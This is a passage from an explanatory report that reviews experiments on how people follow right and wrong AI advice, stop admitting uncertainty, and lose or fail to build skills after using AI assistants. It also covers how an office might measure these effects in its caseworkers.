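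They tested this in three preregistered experiments, meaning they published their hypotheses before collecting data. Altogether, 1,372 people answered 9,593 puzzles from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious answer that is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

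In Study 1, Shaw and Nave had 359 people each solve seven puzzles in a university laboratory. They gave 238 of them a chat window running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, while the other 121 had no chatbot. Participants with the chatbot could ask it as much as they liked or ignore it, and they typed in their own answers. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on about half the puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer on the rest, each with a short, confident rationale.

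People without the chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with it got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and these figures include the rest. When they consulted it, they followed right advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent. These pooled rates imply a sensitivity of about 0.62. That figure is only illustrative, because Shaw and Nave didn't calculate sensitivity for each person, and pooling people with different leanings tends to understate it.

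Participants' confidence in their answers rose 11.7 points, from an average of 65.3 out of 100 without the chatbot to 77.0 with it. Accuracy across right and wrong advice rose by only about 5 points, so people were more overconfident with the chatbot than without it. Participants who happened to get more wrong advice were not reliably less confident. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and those with higher scores on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

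The 79.8 per cent overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because the wrong advice was always the obvious wrong answer, which many people would have given anyway. Shaw and Nave didn't collect answers before people could ask the chatbot, so nobody can calculate relative self-reliance for individuals, but the group averages allow an estimate. If the chatbot made no difference on puzzles where people didn't ask it, the whole 25.2-point gain from right advice came from the 54.4 per cent of puzzles where they did, a gain of about 46 points on those puzzles. The 14.3-point loss from wrong advice likewise becomes about 27 points.

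People followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time, so they would have got about 46 per cent of those puzzles right on their own. Correct advice fixed roughly 46 of every 54 answers that would have been wrong, and wrong advice spoiled roughly 27 of every 46 that would have been right. Relative AI reliance is therefore about 0.86 and relative self-reliance about 0.4, assuming that correct advice never made a right answer wrong and wrong advice never made a wrong answer right.

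Experiments that ask for a first answer have often found almost the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether 16 hotel reviews were real or fake, with AI advice that was wrong on half of them. Among the 100 who saw only the AI's verdict, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance 0.72. Among the 99 who also saw which words had influenced the verdict, the figures were 0.39 and 0.69. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. People who had disagreed with the AI when it was right switched to its answer only 34 per cent of the time, while people who had been right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 80 per cent of the time. Berger and colleagues conclude that people relied on the AI too little and were also poor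 at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

So people don't always follow machines too much. Shaw and Nave's participants chose when to ask, hadn't yet settled on an answer, and got a fluent written argument. Most participants in the other experiments had already made up their minds when they saw a classifier's verdict. It isn't clear which of these differences matters most, but the caseworker reading a finished draft is in a position much closer to that of Shaw and Nave's participants.

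### How often the AI must be right

Study 1 also allows a simple break-even calculation. If the AI is right on a share q of questions, and people behave as they did in the experiment, their average accuracy with access to it is 31.5 + q × (71.0 − 31.5). This equals the unaided 45.8 per cent when

q = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 0.36.

Access to the chatbot would therefore raise accuracy whenever it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. The sabotaged chatbot in the experiment was wrong on half the puzzles, yet people with access to it were still slightly more accurate on average, at about 51 per cent. With a model that was right 99 per cent of the time, their average accuracy would be about 71 per cent.

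The threshold rises with people's unaided accuracy. In Study 3, some participants were paid for accuracy and told after each answer whether it was correct. Their unaided accuracy was 64.2 per cent, for which the same calculation gives a threshold of about 53 per cent. The threshold would be higher still for competent professionals.

The calculation assumes that behaviour stays the same, but with a model that is almost always right, people would probably ask more often and check less. They would then be more accurate when the advice is right and less accurate when it is wrong. The calculation is useful mainly as a warning that "people followed wrong advice 80 per cent of the time" does not mean "the AI made people worse off".

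### Time pressure, and incentives with feedback

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave tested the effect of time pressure, which a caseworker with forty letters to sign would also face. They gave 485 people the chatbot, removed it for one randomly placed puzzle, and allowed 228 of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, accuracy was 46.9 per cent with no time limit and 32.6 per cent with one. With the chatbot, it was 51.9 per cent with no time limit and 38.9 per cent with one. The time limit lowered accuracy by about as much with the chatbot as without it.

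Shaw and Nave describe correct advice as a buffer against time pressure. They base this on a comparison of frequent users of the chatbot with people who asked it once or never. When the chatbot was right, frequent users' accuracy fell by about 9 points under time pressure, from 80.0 to 71.3 per cent, while the other group's fell by about 17 points. But participants chose how often to use the chatbot, so other differences between the groups may explain the gap. In the pooled data from all three studies, hurried people were more accurate with correct advice than without AI, but time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points in both cases.

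In Study 3, 450 people did much the same task online. Shaw and Nave gave 238 of them $0.20 and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. This group overrode wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, against 20.0 per cent in the control group. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 92.2 per cent of the time against 87.6 per cent, so they weren't just more suspicious of advice in general.

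| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Sensitivity d′ | Bias c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Study 3, control | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

The last two columns are calculated from the pooled rates and are as rough as the 0.62 for Study 1. They suggest that incentives with feedback mostly improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, and only slightly weakened their tendency to follow advice. The negative sensitivity under time pressure probably doesn't mean that people preferred wrong advice. The difference from the control group could be due to chance, and Shaw and Nave counted puzzles that people didn't finish in time as wrong answers,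 which may have lowered the follow rate for right advice.

Doubling the override rate is a large effect, but participants still followed more than half of the wrong advice. The motivated group got 45.5 per cent of puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent without it. In the control group the figures were 30.7 and 42.4 per cent. Wrong advice lowered the motivated group's accuracy at least as much as the control group's, because the motivated group was more accurate without the chatbot.

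Shaw and Nave always applied the payment and the feedback together, so their separate effects can't be determined. If the effect came mainly from the feedback, the result may not apply to accurate models. Participants could learn from the feedback that the chatbot was wrong about half the time, which gave them good reason to check it. A caseworker who got the same kind of feedback on a model that is right 99 times in 100 would mostly learn that checking rarely helps.

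Pooling the three studies, Shaw and Nave classified every case in which someone asked the chatbot about a puzzle and got wrong advice. People followed the advice in 73.2 per cent of cases, overrode it and answered correctly in 19.7 per cent, and overrode it but still answered wrongly in 7.1 per cent. Shaw and Nave call the first group surrender and the second offloading. But they define surrender as not thinking, and their classification uses only the answer. It therefore counts people as surrendering even if they worked through the chatbot's rationale and found it convincing, or had already reached the same wrong answer. The studies also had no human adviser for comparison, a gap that Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues point to when they call surrender ordinary deference.

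### Declining to answer

The puzzles didn't let people say "I don't know", an option that often matters more in practice. A caseworker who can't tell whether a claimant qualifies can hold the letter back and ask. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five studies with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice makes people less likely to say they don't know. They preregistered four of the studies and ran the fifth as a direct replication.

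Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that people rarely write about online, and deliberately used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. This meant that people who followed its advice couldn't be making a sensible choice to delegate to a reliable tool. Stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google frequently got most of the questions right, though all of them failed on the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy.

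In Study 1a, participants without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6 per cent. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used stored answers. In that study, participants without AI declined 44 per cent of the questions and those who could ask for AI answers declined 3 per cent. Studies 2 to 4 added stakes for half the participants, who gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically.

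| Study | Stakes | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | ±$0.10 | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | None | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | ±$0.10 | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, automatic advice | None | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, automatic advice | ±$0.10 | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups without stakes, people got 27.5 per cent of the questions right on their own and 9.2 per cent with the AI, so they must have given up some correct answers that they knew or would have reached. Only Study 2 asked about confidence. When there were no stakes, it averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. When there were stakes, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. People usually move about a third of the way towards another person's advice, according to research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite.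 Capraro described the response to AI advice in an interview with IBM Think as "outsourcing the judgment altogether".

The fall in refusals in the groups without stakes is less damning than it looks, because a wrong answer cost nothing and people with a plausible answer had no reason to leave the box empty. The groups with stakes are more informative. Their gains and losses were equal, so answering paid only if a person was more than 50 per cent likely to be right. People with the AI were about 74 per cent confident, so answering made sense given what they believed, and their mistake was being too confident. On the averages from Study 3, someone without AI would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions and someone with it about 36 cents.

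Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people decline more often, and that AI access would weaken this effect. The prediction failed in all three studies. Stakes made people in some groups decline slightly more often, by about the same amount with and without AI. But stakes did make people with AI ask for advice less often (4.5 times in six instead of 5.3 in Study 3) and answer correctly more often. Stakes did not change the accuracy of people without AI in Studies 3 and 4, so people with AI probably improved because they relied less on the model.

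In the table, people without AI declined to answer far less often in Study 2 than in the other studies. Study 2 was the only one that asked for a confidence rating after every question. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the rating encouraged guessing and dropped it from Study 3, where refusals rose again, to 32 per cent. Different people took part in each study, so this isn't proof, but an evaluator who wants to know how often staff admit they are unsure should probably not ask them for a confidence score on every case.

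### Limits of the laboratory

Experimenters make the AI wrong far more often than any current model would be on such tasks, because they need enough wrong answers to measure how often people override them. Study 1's 238 participants with a chatbot saw a total of 1,666 puzzles. With an error rate of one in a hundred, the chatbot would have been wrong on about 17, and participants would have asked it about only nine of those, too few to estimate an override rate. So Shaw and Nave set the error rate at about 50 per cent, Schemmer and colleagues at 50, and Marcoccia and colleagues close to 100.

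The experiment's design could bias the results in either direction. The chatbot had a high error rate, and people who catch it in an obvious mistake may start checking it, so the override rate may be below 20 per cent among people who have used a reliable model for a year. Parasuraman and Manzey's review of automation research supports that expectation. On the other hand, the participants could win only cents on puzzles they would never see again, and a nurse checking a dose has much stronger reasons to be careful. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether people stop admitting ignorance to the same degree when the advice is usually right.

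The participants also had few ways to check the AI's answers. Shaw and Nave told online participants not to use outside help, so the only way to verify an answer was to solve the puzzle. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people looked anything up. In the office, a caseworker can open the claimant's file with one click, and whether they do is the behaviour that matters. Most of the wider literature has a similar problem with its participants. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, usually crowd workers, and about half listed this as a limitation. Few followed people long enough to see reliance develop.

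The measures treat advice as either right or wrong. This works for a puzzle or a diagnosis, but Raees and Papangelis note that the outputs of generative AI often have no fixed correct answer. A draft letter can state the right award but include a misleading sentence about appeals and fail to mention the daughter who handles the post. An evaluator could score each part separately, but would have to decide beforehand which omissions to count.

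Wrong advice in these experiments tests how closely people check what they are given, much as a test email from the IT department tests whether staff click on suspicious links. The harm in a real setting also depends on how often the model errs and how serious each error is. Suppose the caseworker overrides 20 per cent of wrong drafts, like Study 3's control group, and two of her 200 weekly drafts are wrong. Then about 80 wrong letters go out in a fifty-week year. At the motivated group's rate of 42.3 per cent, about 58 would. Whether 80 is too many depends on what the office would have sent without the model, which the experiment can't show. It also can't detect harm that comes with correct advice, such as the caseworker forgetting how to work out an award.

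## Testing what people can do once the assistant is gone

To find out whether the caseworker can still work out an award, someone has to take the drafts away and watch her try. Researchers do this systematically with a withdrawal design. They assign people at random to two groups, and one group works with an AI while the other does the same tasks without it. Then they remove the AI and give both groups the same test. The withdrawal effect is

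mean unaided score of people who had the AI − mean unaided score of people who never had it.

The AI's effect is negative when people who had it do worse alone than people who didn't. Scores from the phase when people still have the AI can't replace a test without it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people did better with AI than they later did without it. Once the AI was gone, those who had asked for its help solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who hadn't. People chose whether to ask, so part of the gap may be due to weaker solvers asking more often.

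A negative withdrawal effect can mean that people with the AI got worse, or that they stayed the same while the control group improved through practice. Only a lasting decline counts as deskilling. Missed practice matters most for students and trainees, and decline matters most for experienced staff. Testing everyone before and after the experiment helps distinguish the two.

How long people used the AI also affects how to interpret a drop in performance. Ten minutes with a chatbot can't wear away a skill someone has had for twenty years, so a drop after ten minutes must come from missed practice or a passing state such as annoyance. Passing states affect a test given straight afterwards but mostly not one given a week later. People warned of a test may study the AI's explanations, while people who aren't warned behave more like the caseworker, who has no reason to think the system will go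 down. People also get less practice from an AI that supplies finished answers than from one that gives hints.

### Ten minutes with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three withdrawal experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people did 15 fraction problems, the hardest of which were similar to (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). Just over half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the model every solution in advance, so people could type "answer?" and get the right one. They removed the sidebar without warning for the last three problems. The session took about 13 minutes, pay didn't depend on the answers, and anyone could skip a problem.

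On those last three problems, people who had used the AI solved 57 per cent and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent. Cramer (2026), in *Cognitive scientists found using AI for just 10 minutes impairs brain performance*, reported a solve rate "approximately 20% lower" and twice as much skipping. The solve rate was 17 percentage points lower, or 23 per cent of the control group's rate, so the 20 per cent is a rounded relative figure. Skipping was about 1.8 times as frequent.

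Giving up explains only part of the gap, although the paper's title puts persistence first. People who had used the AI correctly solved about 71 per cent of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83 per cent for the control group. If the AI group had skipped problems as rarely as the control group but kept the same accuracy, it would have solved about 63 per cent of all the problems, closing 6 points of the 17-point gap.

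The 17-point gap is probably an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and people with an AI supplying the answers could easily pass that cut. The study excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. If both groups had the same mix of abilities, about 44 people who stayed in the AI group would have been excluded without the AI's help. If those 44 solved one in five of the last problems, the rest of the AI group solved about 69 per cent, only 5 or 6 points behind the control group.

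Liu and colleagues noticed the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people, this time excluding people based on a short test given before anyone had the AI. The gap shrank to 6 points, with the AI group scoring 71 per cent and the control group 77, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.019). The AI group skipped 10 per cent of problems and the control group 7, a difference that could easily be chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76 per cent and skipped 8 per cent of questions, while the control group scored 89 per cent and skipped 1 per cent. That gap is larger, but the experiment had only 168 people.

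The repeat experiment also tried to control for the shock of losing a tool. The control group had a sidebar with three worked solutions they had already seen, and it disappeared when the assistant did. Losing the sidebar is less of a shock than losing an assistant that could answer every question, so irritation may still explain some of the remaining gap.

At the end, Liu and colleagues asked people how they had used the AI. The 61 per cent who mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the last problems, and the 27 per cent who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. The 12 per cent who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89 per cent, well above the control group, although both groups had worked unaided. The non-users must have been better at fractions or more motivated to begin with, in a way that three easy problems beforehand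 didn't reveal. The people who chose hints may have differed from the people who chose answers in the same way, so these results don't show that asking for hints is safe.

### Answers or hints

To find out whether hints are safer, a researcher has to decide who gets them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) decided this for nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Each of four 90-minute sessions began with an ordinary lesson, continued with practice problems and ended with an exam on the same concepts, taken without laptops, books or notes (Dolan, 2026, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades.

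One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which gave step-by-step hints and withheld answers. Practice marks were 48 per cent higher with GPT Base and 127 per cent higher with GPT Tutor than in the textbook group. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. These percentages are relative differences, not percentage points.

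The GPT Base result is weaker evidence about well-behaved models than it looks. The model got the practice problems right only 51 per cent of the time and most pupils just asked it for the answer, so some of them were copying mistakes. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor gave hints and had been supplied with correct solutions by the researchers, so the experiment can't show which of these differences protected pupils. Liu and colleagues' model gave correct answers and still left people slightly worse off, which suggests that wrong answers aren't the whole explanation.

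Pupils didn't notice the loss. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as everyone else, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done. So asking the caseworker whether she could still manage alone would be a poor substitute for testing her.

Later experiments have not consistently found that hints are better. In a November 2026 review for Stanford's AI Hub for Education, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe a trial by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students. Students who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation scored higher afterwards than students whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. Walker and colleagues suggest that the content of the help may matter more than whether the tool withholds the answer. Teachers wrote the guidance in GPT Tutor, whereas a model generated the hints in the later trial.

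The Stanford repository held 1,686 papers on AI in education at the end of June 2026, and Walker and colleagues count 52 that meet their standard for strong causal evidence. Many of the rest describe how people use AI without testing its effects. Forty-two of the 52 are about tools for students, and much of that work was done in universities. The reviewers found that AI tends to help learning more when students use it to understand material than when it produces work for them, though neither use helps consistently.

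One of the 52 found a clear benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. On a supervised test without AI, students who had been allowed to use AI earlier scored 6.7 points above the control group's 56.3 per cent. They were also more likely to break the rules of that test, which may have inflated their scores, but a smaller gain remained a week later. These students most often used the AI to explain the material, which was new to them. Liu and colleagues' participants already knew fractions, so they had little to learn from an explanation.

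### Programmers learning a new tool

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a trial with 52 mostly junior software engineers in January 2026. All of them used Python regularly, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

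The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the control group, which worked without AI, averaged 67 per cent. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control group's score, though Anthropic describes it as "17% lower". The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance, so they understood less without working much faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which Anthropic attributes to the control group running into more errors and having to fix them.

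Anthropic had told the participants that a quiz would follow, although it also encouraged them to work fast. A warning evidently doesn't make people study what the AI gives them. Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent, about the same as people working without AI. These groups are tiny, and again people chose their own way of working. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) groups this trial with others that randomise access to AI but only observe how people use it, so only the effect of access can be read as causal.

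The table below lists the results that report comparable scores. The last column gives the gap in standard deviations so that tests of different difficulty can be compared.

| Study | Time with the AI | Unaided score after AI | Score without AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions | under 15 minutes | 57% | 74% | −0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, repeat | under 15 minutes | 71% | 77% | −0.20 |
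| Liu and colleagues, reading | under 15 minutes | 76% | 89% | −0.42 |
| Anthropic, new library | up to 35 minutes | 50% | 67% | −0.74 |
| Contractor and Reyes, new topic | one session | 63% | 56% | +0.27 |

The last column is the best place to start when planning a test at work. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of d standard deviations, a study needs roughly 16/d² people in each group. That means about 30 people per group for the gap in Anthropic's trial and 400 for the gap in Liu and colleagues' repeat experiment. A benefits office that divided its sixty caseworkers into two groups could miss a small loss. It would learn more by testing the same people several times.

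### Weeks and months of use

In the MIT Media Lab study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), participants judged in weeks 0, 2 and 4 whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. They first judged four items alone, then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and finally judged new items alone. Of 105 people who started, 67 supplied usable data.

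Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 points on average. Accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and almost all of the fall came from fake items that people took for real. Both scores come from tests that people took straight after a session with the chatbot, so Rani and colleagues did not measure a decline from before the study started, which is how MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the result.

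The best measure of lasting loss is the score from the start of each session, before people had spoken to the chatbot that day. It fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance (p = 0.127). Rani and colleagues infer that people partly recovered between sessions, and that the sharper fall came from short-term dependence or tiredness after the conversations. The study had no control group without AI, so scores may have fallen because participants were bored by the third session or because the later items were harder.

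The MIT researchers also recommend chatbots that ask questions over chatbots that give answers. People tended to do better alone when the chatbot had asked guiding questions, but the correlation is modest (r = 0.29) and is one of many the researchers calculated from the same conversations. Asking people how confident they were, which seems like a similar kind of prompting, was correlated with worse performance afterwards (r = −0.42).

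The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and an AI can mark possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The rate fell by 6 points, or about a fifth, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

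The study didn't randomly assign doctors or patients, so the fall could have other explanations. Detection may already have been declining, and comparing one period before the change with one period after can't rule that out. It may also vary with the season. Patients examined without AI after the change may have been healthier or younger than those before it, since doctors could now use the AI for the others. Workload could matter too, because doctors with fuller lists have less time to look. Budzyń and colleagues still found lower detection after adjusting for some differences between examinations, but they could adjust only for differences that had been recorded.

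*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that thirteen doctors in Norway performed before they had the AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
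|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was reliably worse after the AI was removed than before. The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but their later gain over the first phase nearly disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the AI for other patients when they did the unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss among the Polish doctors may therefore be a habit that fades once doctors stop using the AI.

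The trial doesn't completely rule out a loss of skill from using the tool. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, which suggests that they largely ignored it and so had little chance to lose skill by relying on it. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, and the resulting improvement could have hidden a loss. For experienced doctors, the trial's estimate is compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall to a 12 per cent rise in the odds of finding a polyp.

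Individual doctors' rates moved in both directions. One experienced doctor's fell from 36 per cent before the AI to 28 per cent after it, while another's rose from 14 to 28. With a hundred examinations in each phase and a true rate of 30 per cent, chance alone will often move a doctor's rate by 10 points. A manager who tested one caseworker on a few dozen old cases and found her slightly worse than last year would have learned almost nothing about whether her skills had declined.

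### When losing a skill is no loss

The comparison with calculators is also an objection to the withdrawal design. If the AI calculates awards correctly, a caseworker's forgetting how to do the arithmetic may be no greater a loss than forgetting long division, yet a test of unaided performance would count it as harm. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that language models replace a broad range of skills, but this doesn't settle which of those skills people still need.

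The objection fails where a person needs the same skill to check the AI. Suppose the caseworker handles 10,000 letters a year and one draft in a hundred is wrong. If she reads every draft and spots 80 per cent of the wrong ones, 20 wrong letters go out. If relying on the AI has reduced that to 50 per cent, 50 go out. If she signs everything unread, 100 go out however skilled she is, so her loss of skill does not harm claimants for now. But the office can't then restore real review simply by telling her to read the drafts again.

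Checking an answer often takes less skill than producing one. Someone who can't solve an equation can test a proposed solution by putting the number back in, and someone using a calculator needs only a rough sense of how large the answer should be. Anthropic expects that remembering the exact syntax of functions will matter less as AI writes more code. Evaluators should therefore work out what checking involves in the setting they are studying and test that ability separately, by giving people both finished work that contains mistakes and cases to solve from scratch.

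Most of the evidence that the two abilities can suffer together comes from programming. In Anthropic's trial, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, AI use impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging, which the paper's abstract presents as skills for supervising AI. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), beginners built a web application, and the researchers then deleted the instructions that made it wait for its data and undo a failed enrolment. The application still looked fine under ideal conditions. Beginners who had used AI without restriction searched for the fault mainly among the buttons and other visible parts. They had never learned how the hidden part worked, so this is missed learning rather than decline, but an employer who needs them to find the fault has the same problem either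 way.

Better models strengthen the calculator objection. If only one draft in a thousand is wrong, the caseworker's lost ability leads to 3 extra wrong letters a year instead of 30. An office could also keep the skill in a few specialists and let everyone else forget. That may be sensible if somebody still trains the specialists, who used to learn by doing the routine awards that the model now drafts. Liu and colleagues also argue that a pupil who skips fractions because a machine can do them will lack what algebra builds on, even if she never adds a fraction by hand.

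### Recovery and the long run

Much of the evidence on lost ability comes from tests taken within minutes of using AI. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use. The few results from later tests are mixed. The news study and the Norwegian trial are both consistent with a loss that largely passes once people stop using the AI. But Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting declines.

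The evidence for gains is similarly short-term. Walker and colleagues found American studies in which the benefits of AI-supported learning lasted three days to a week, and another in which pupils showed no reliable improvement on a delayed test. They conclude that nobody has yet shown long-term gains.

The only evidence covering several years is observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records looked more like AI-assisted work improved more slowly, except among those who had reached the rosters of two elite competitions. The paper's explanation is that the competitions, which forbid AI, select people who used it to practise more and screen out people who used it to avoid practising. It is also possible that users who were losing interest turned to AI and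 would have improved slowly without it.

Walker and colleagues describe a study by Rismanchian and colleagues that compared two kinds of problem on an online mathematics platform. Students can easily paste a text problem into a chatbot, but not a problem that depends on a graph. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on text problems than on graph problems, and on supervised tests they did worse on text problems relative to graph problems. The same students worked on both kinds of problem in the same years, so a general slump in motivation wouldn't explain the difference.

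An office can test whether its own staff would recover by having caseworkers handle old cases unaided before the model arrives, after a few months with it, and again after two weeks without it. Each round would use different cases of matched difficulty. Having some caseworkers start using the model later than others would help the office separate the model's effect from that of a busy winter. The office could also record how many cases each person needs to get back to her earlier score, because a caseworker who is rusty for a morning and one who has to relearn the rules may score the same on the first day.

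## Measuring how much of the work still comes from the person

A caseworker could pass every unaided test and still contribute nothing to the letters she signs, so a loss of human input is different from deskilling, which is a loss of ability. Even an accurate, well-written AI draft can replace her input. It may state a conclusion more mildly than she would have, or give sound reasons that aren't the ones that persuaded her. It will usually sound like the model. Readers also can no longer tell some things about the writer that a letter could once have shown, such as whether she had read the file.

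When a claimant writes to the office in broken English and muddles the dates, the caseworker can see that he may need help with the form. If a chatbot writes his letter, the caseworker will miss this, even if every fact is right.

### Baselines and measures

To measure how much of a piece of writing still comes from the person, an evaluator needs to know what the person would have written without the model. She can ask people for their opinion before they write, assign some of them at random to write without AI, or take a person's draft and compare the model's revision with the person's own.

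Stance is the simplest thing to measure. Raters who don't know how each text was produced label it as for, against or neutral, and the evaluator compares the share of each label across writing methods. Researchers increasingly use another LLM as the rater. This costs less, but they should check a sample of its labels against those of human raters, because the LLM may read model-written prose differently than people do.

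For meaning more broadly, researchers use text embeddings. An embedding model converts a text into a list of several hundred numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. If a and b are the lists for two texts, then

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a. A similarity of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction, and 1 − similarity serves as a distance. The figure is hard to interpret alone, because embedding models differ in how widely they spread texts. It becomes useful when the evaluator divides the distance between a draft and the model's revision by the distance between the draft and the author's own revision. A ratio of 3 would mean that the model changed the draft three times as much as its author did. Embeddings summarise whole texts, though, so a reversed verdict in the last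 sentence may barely affect the result.

Researchers train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to predict a writer's age, politics or personality, using texts by people whose traits they know. They then run it on versions that a model has rewritten. If its predictions are less accurate, the rewriting has removed or disguised some of the clues.

Diversity can only be measured across a group of texts. One measure is the average distance between all pairs of texts, and another is the variance of a stylistic feature such as sentence complexity. If all the caseworkers' letters get better and more alike, each letter will pass review, and the loss of diversity will appear only in the group measures.

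### Heavy users and neutral essays

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without AI and gave the other 55 a chat window running GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. Before analysing the results, the researchers divided these 55 by how much of the text the model had generated, checking people's own estimates against the chat logs. They classed 27 as heavy users. The other 28 had used the model to generate less than 40 per cent of their essay, and 12 of them had refused to let it write any.

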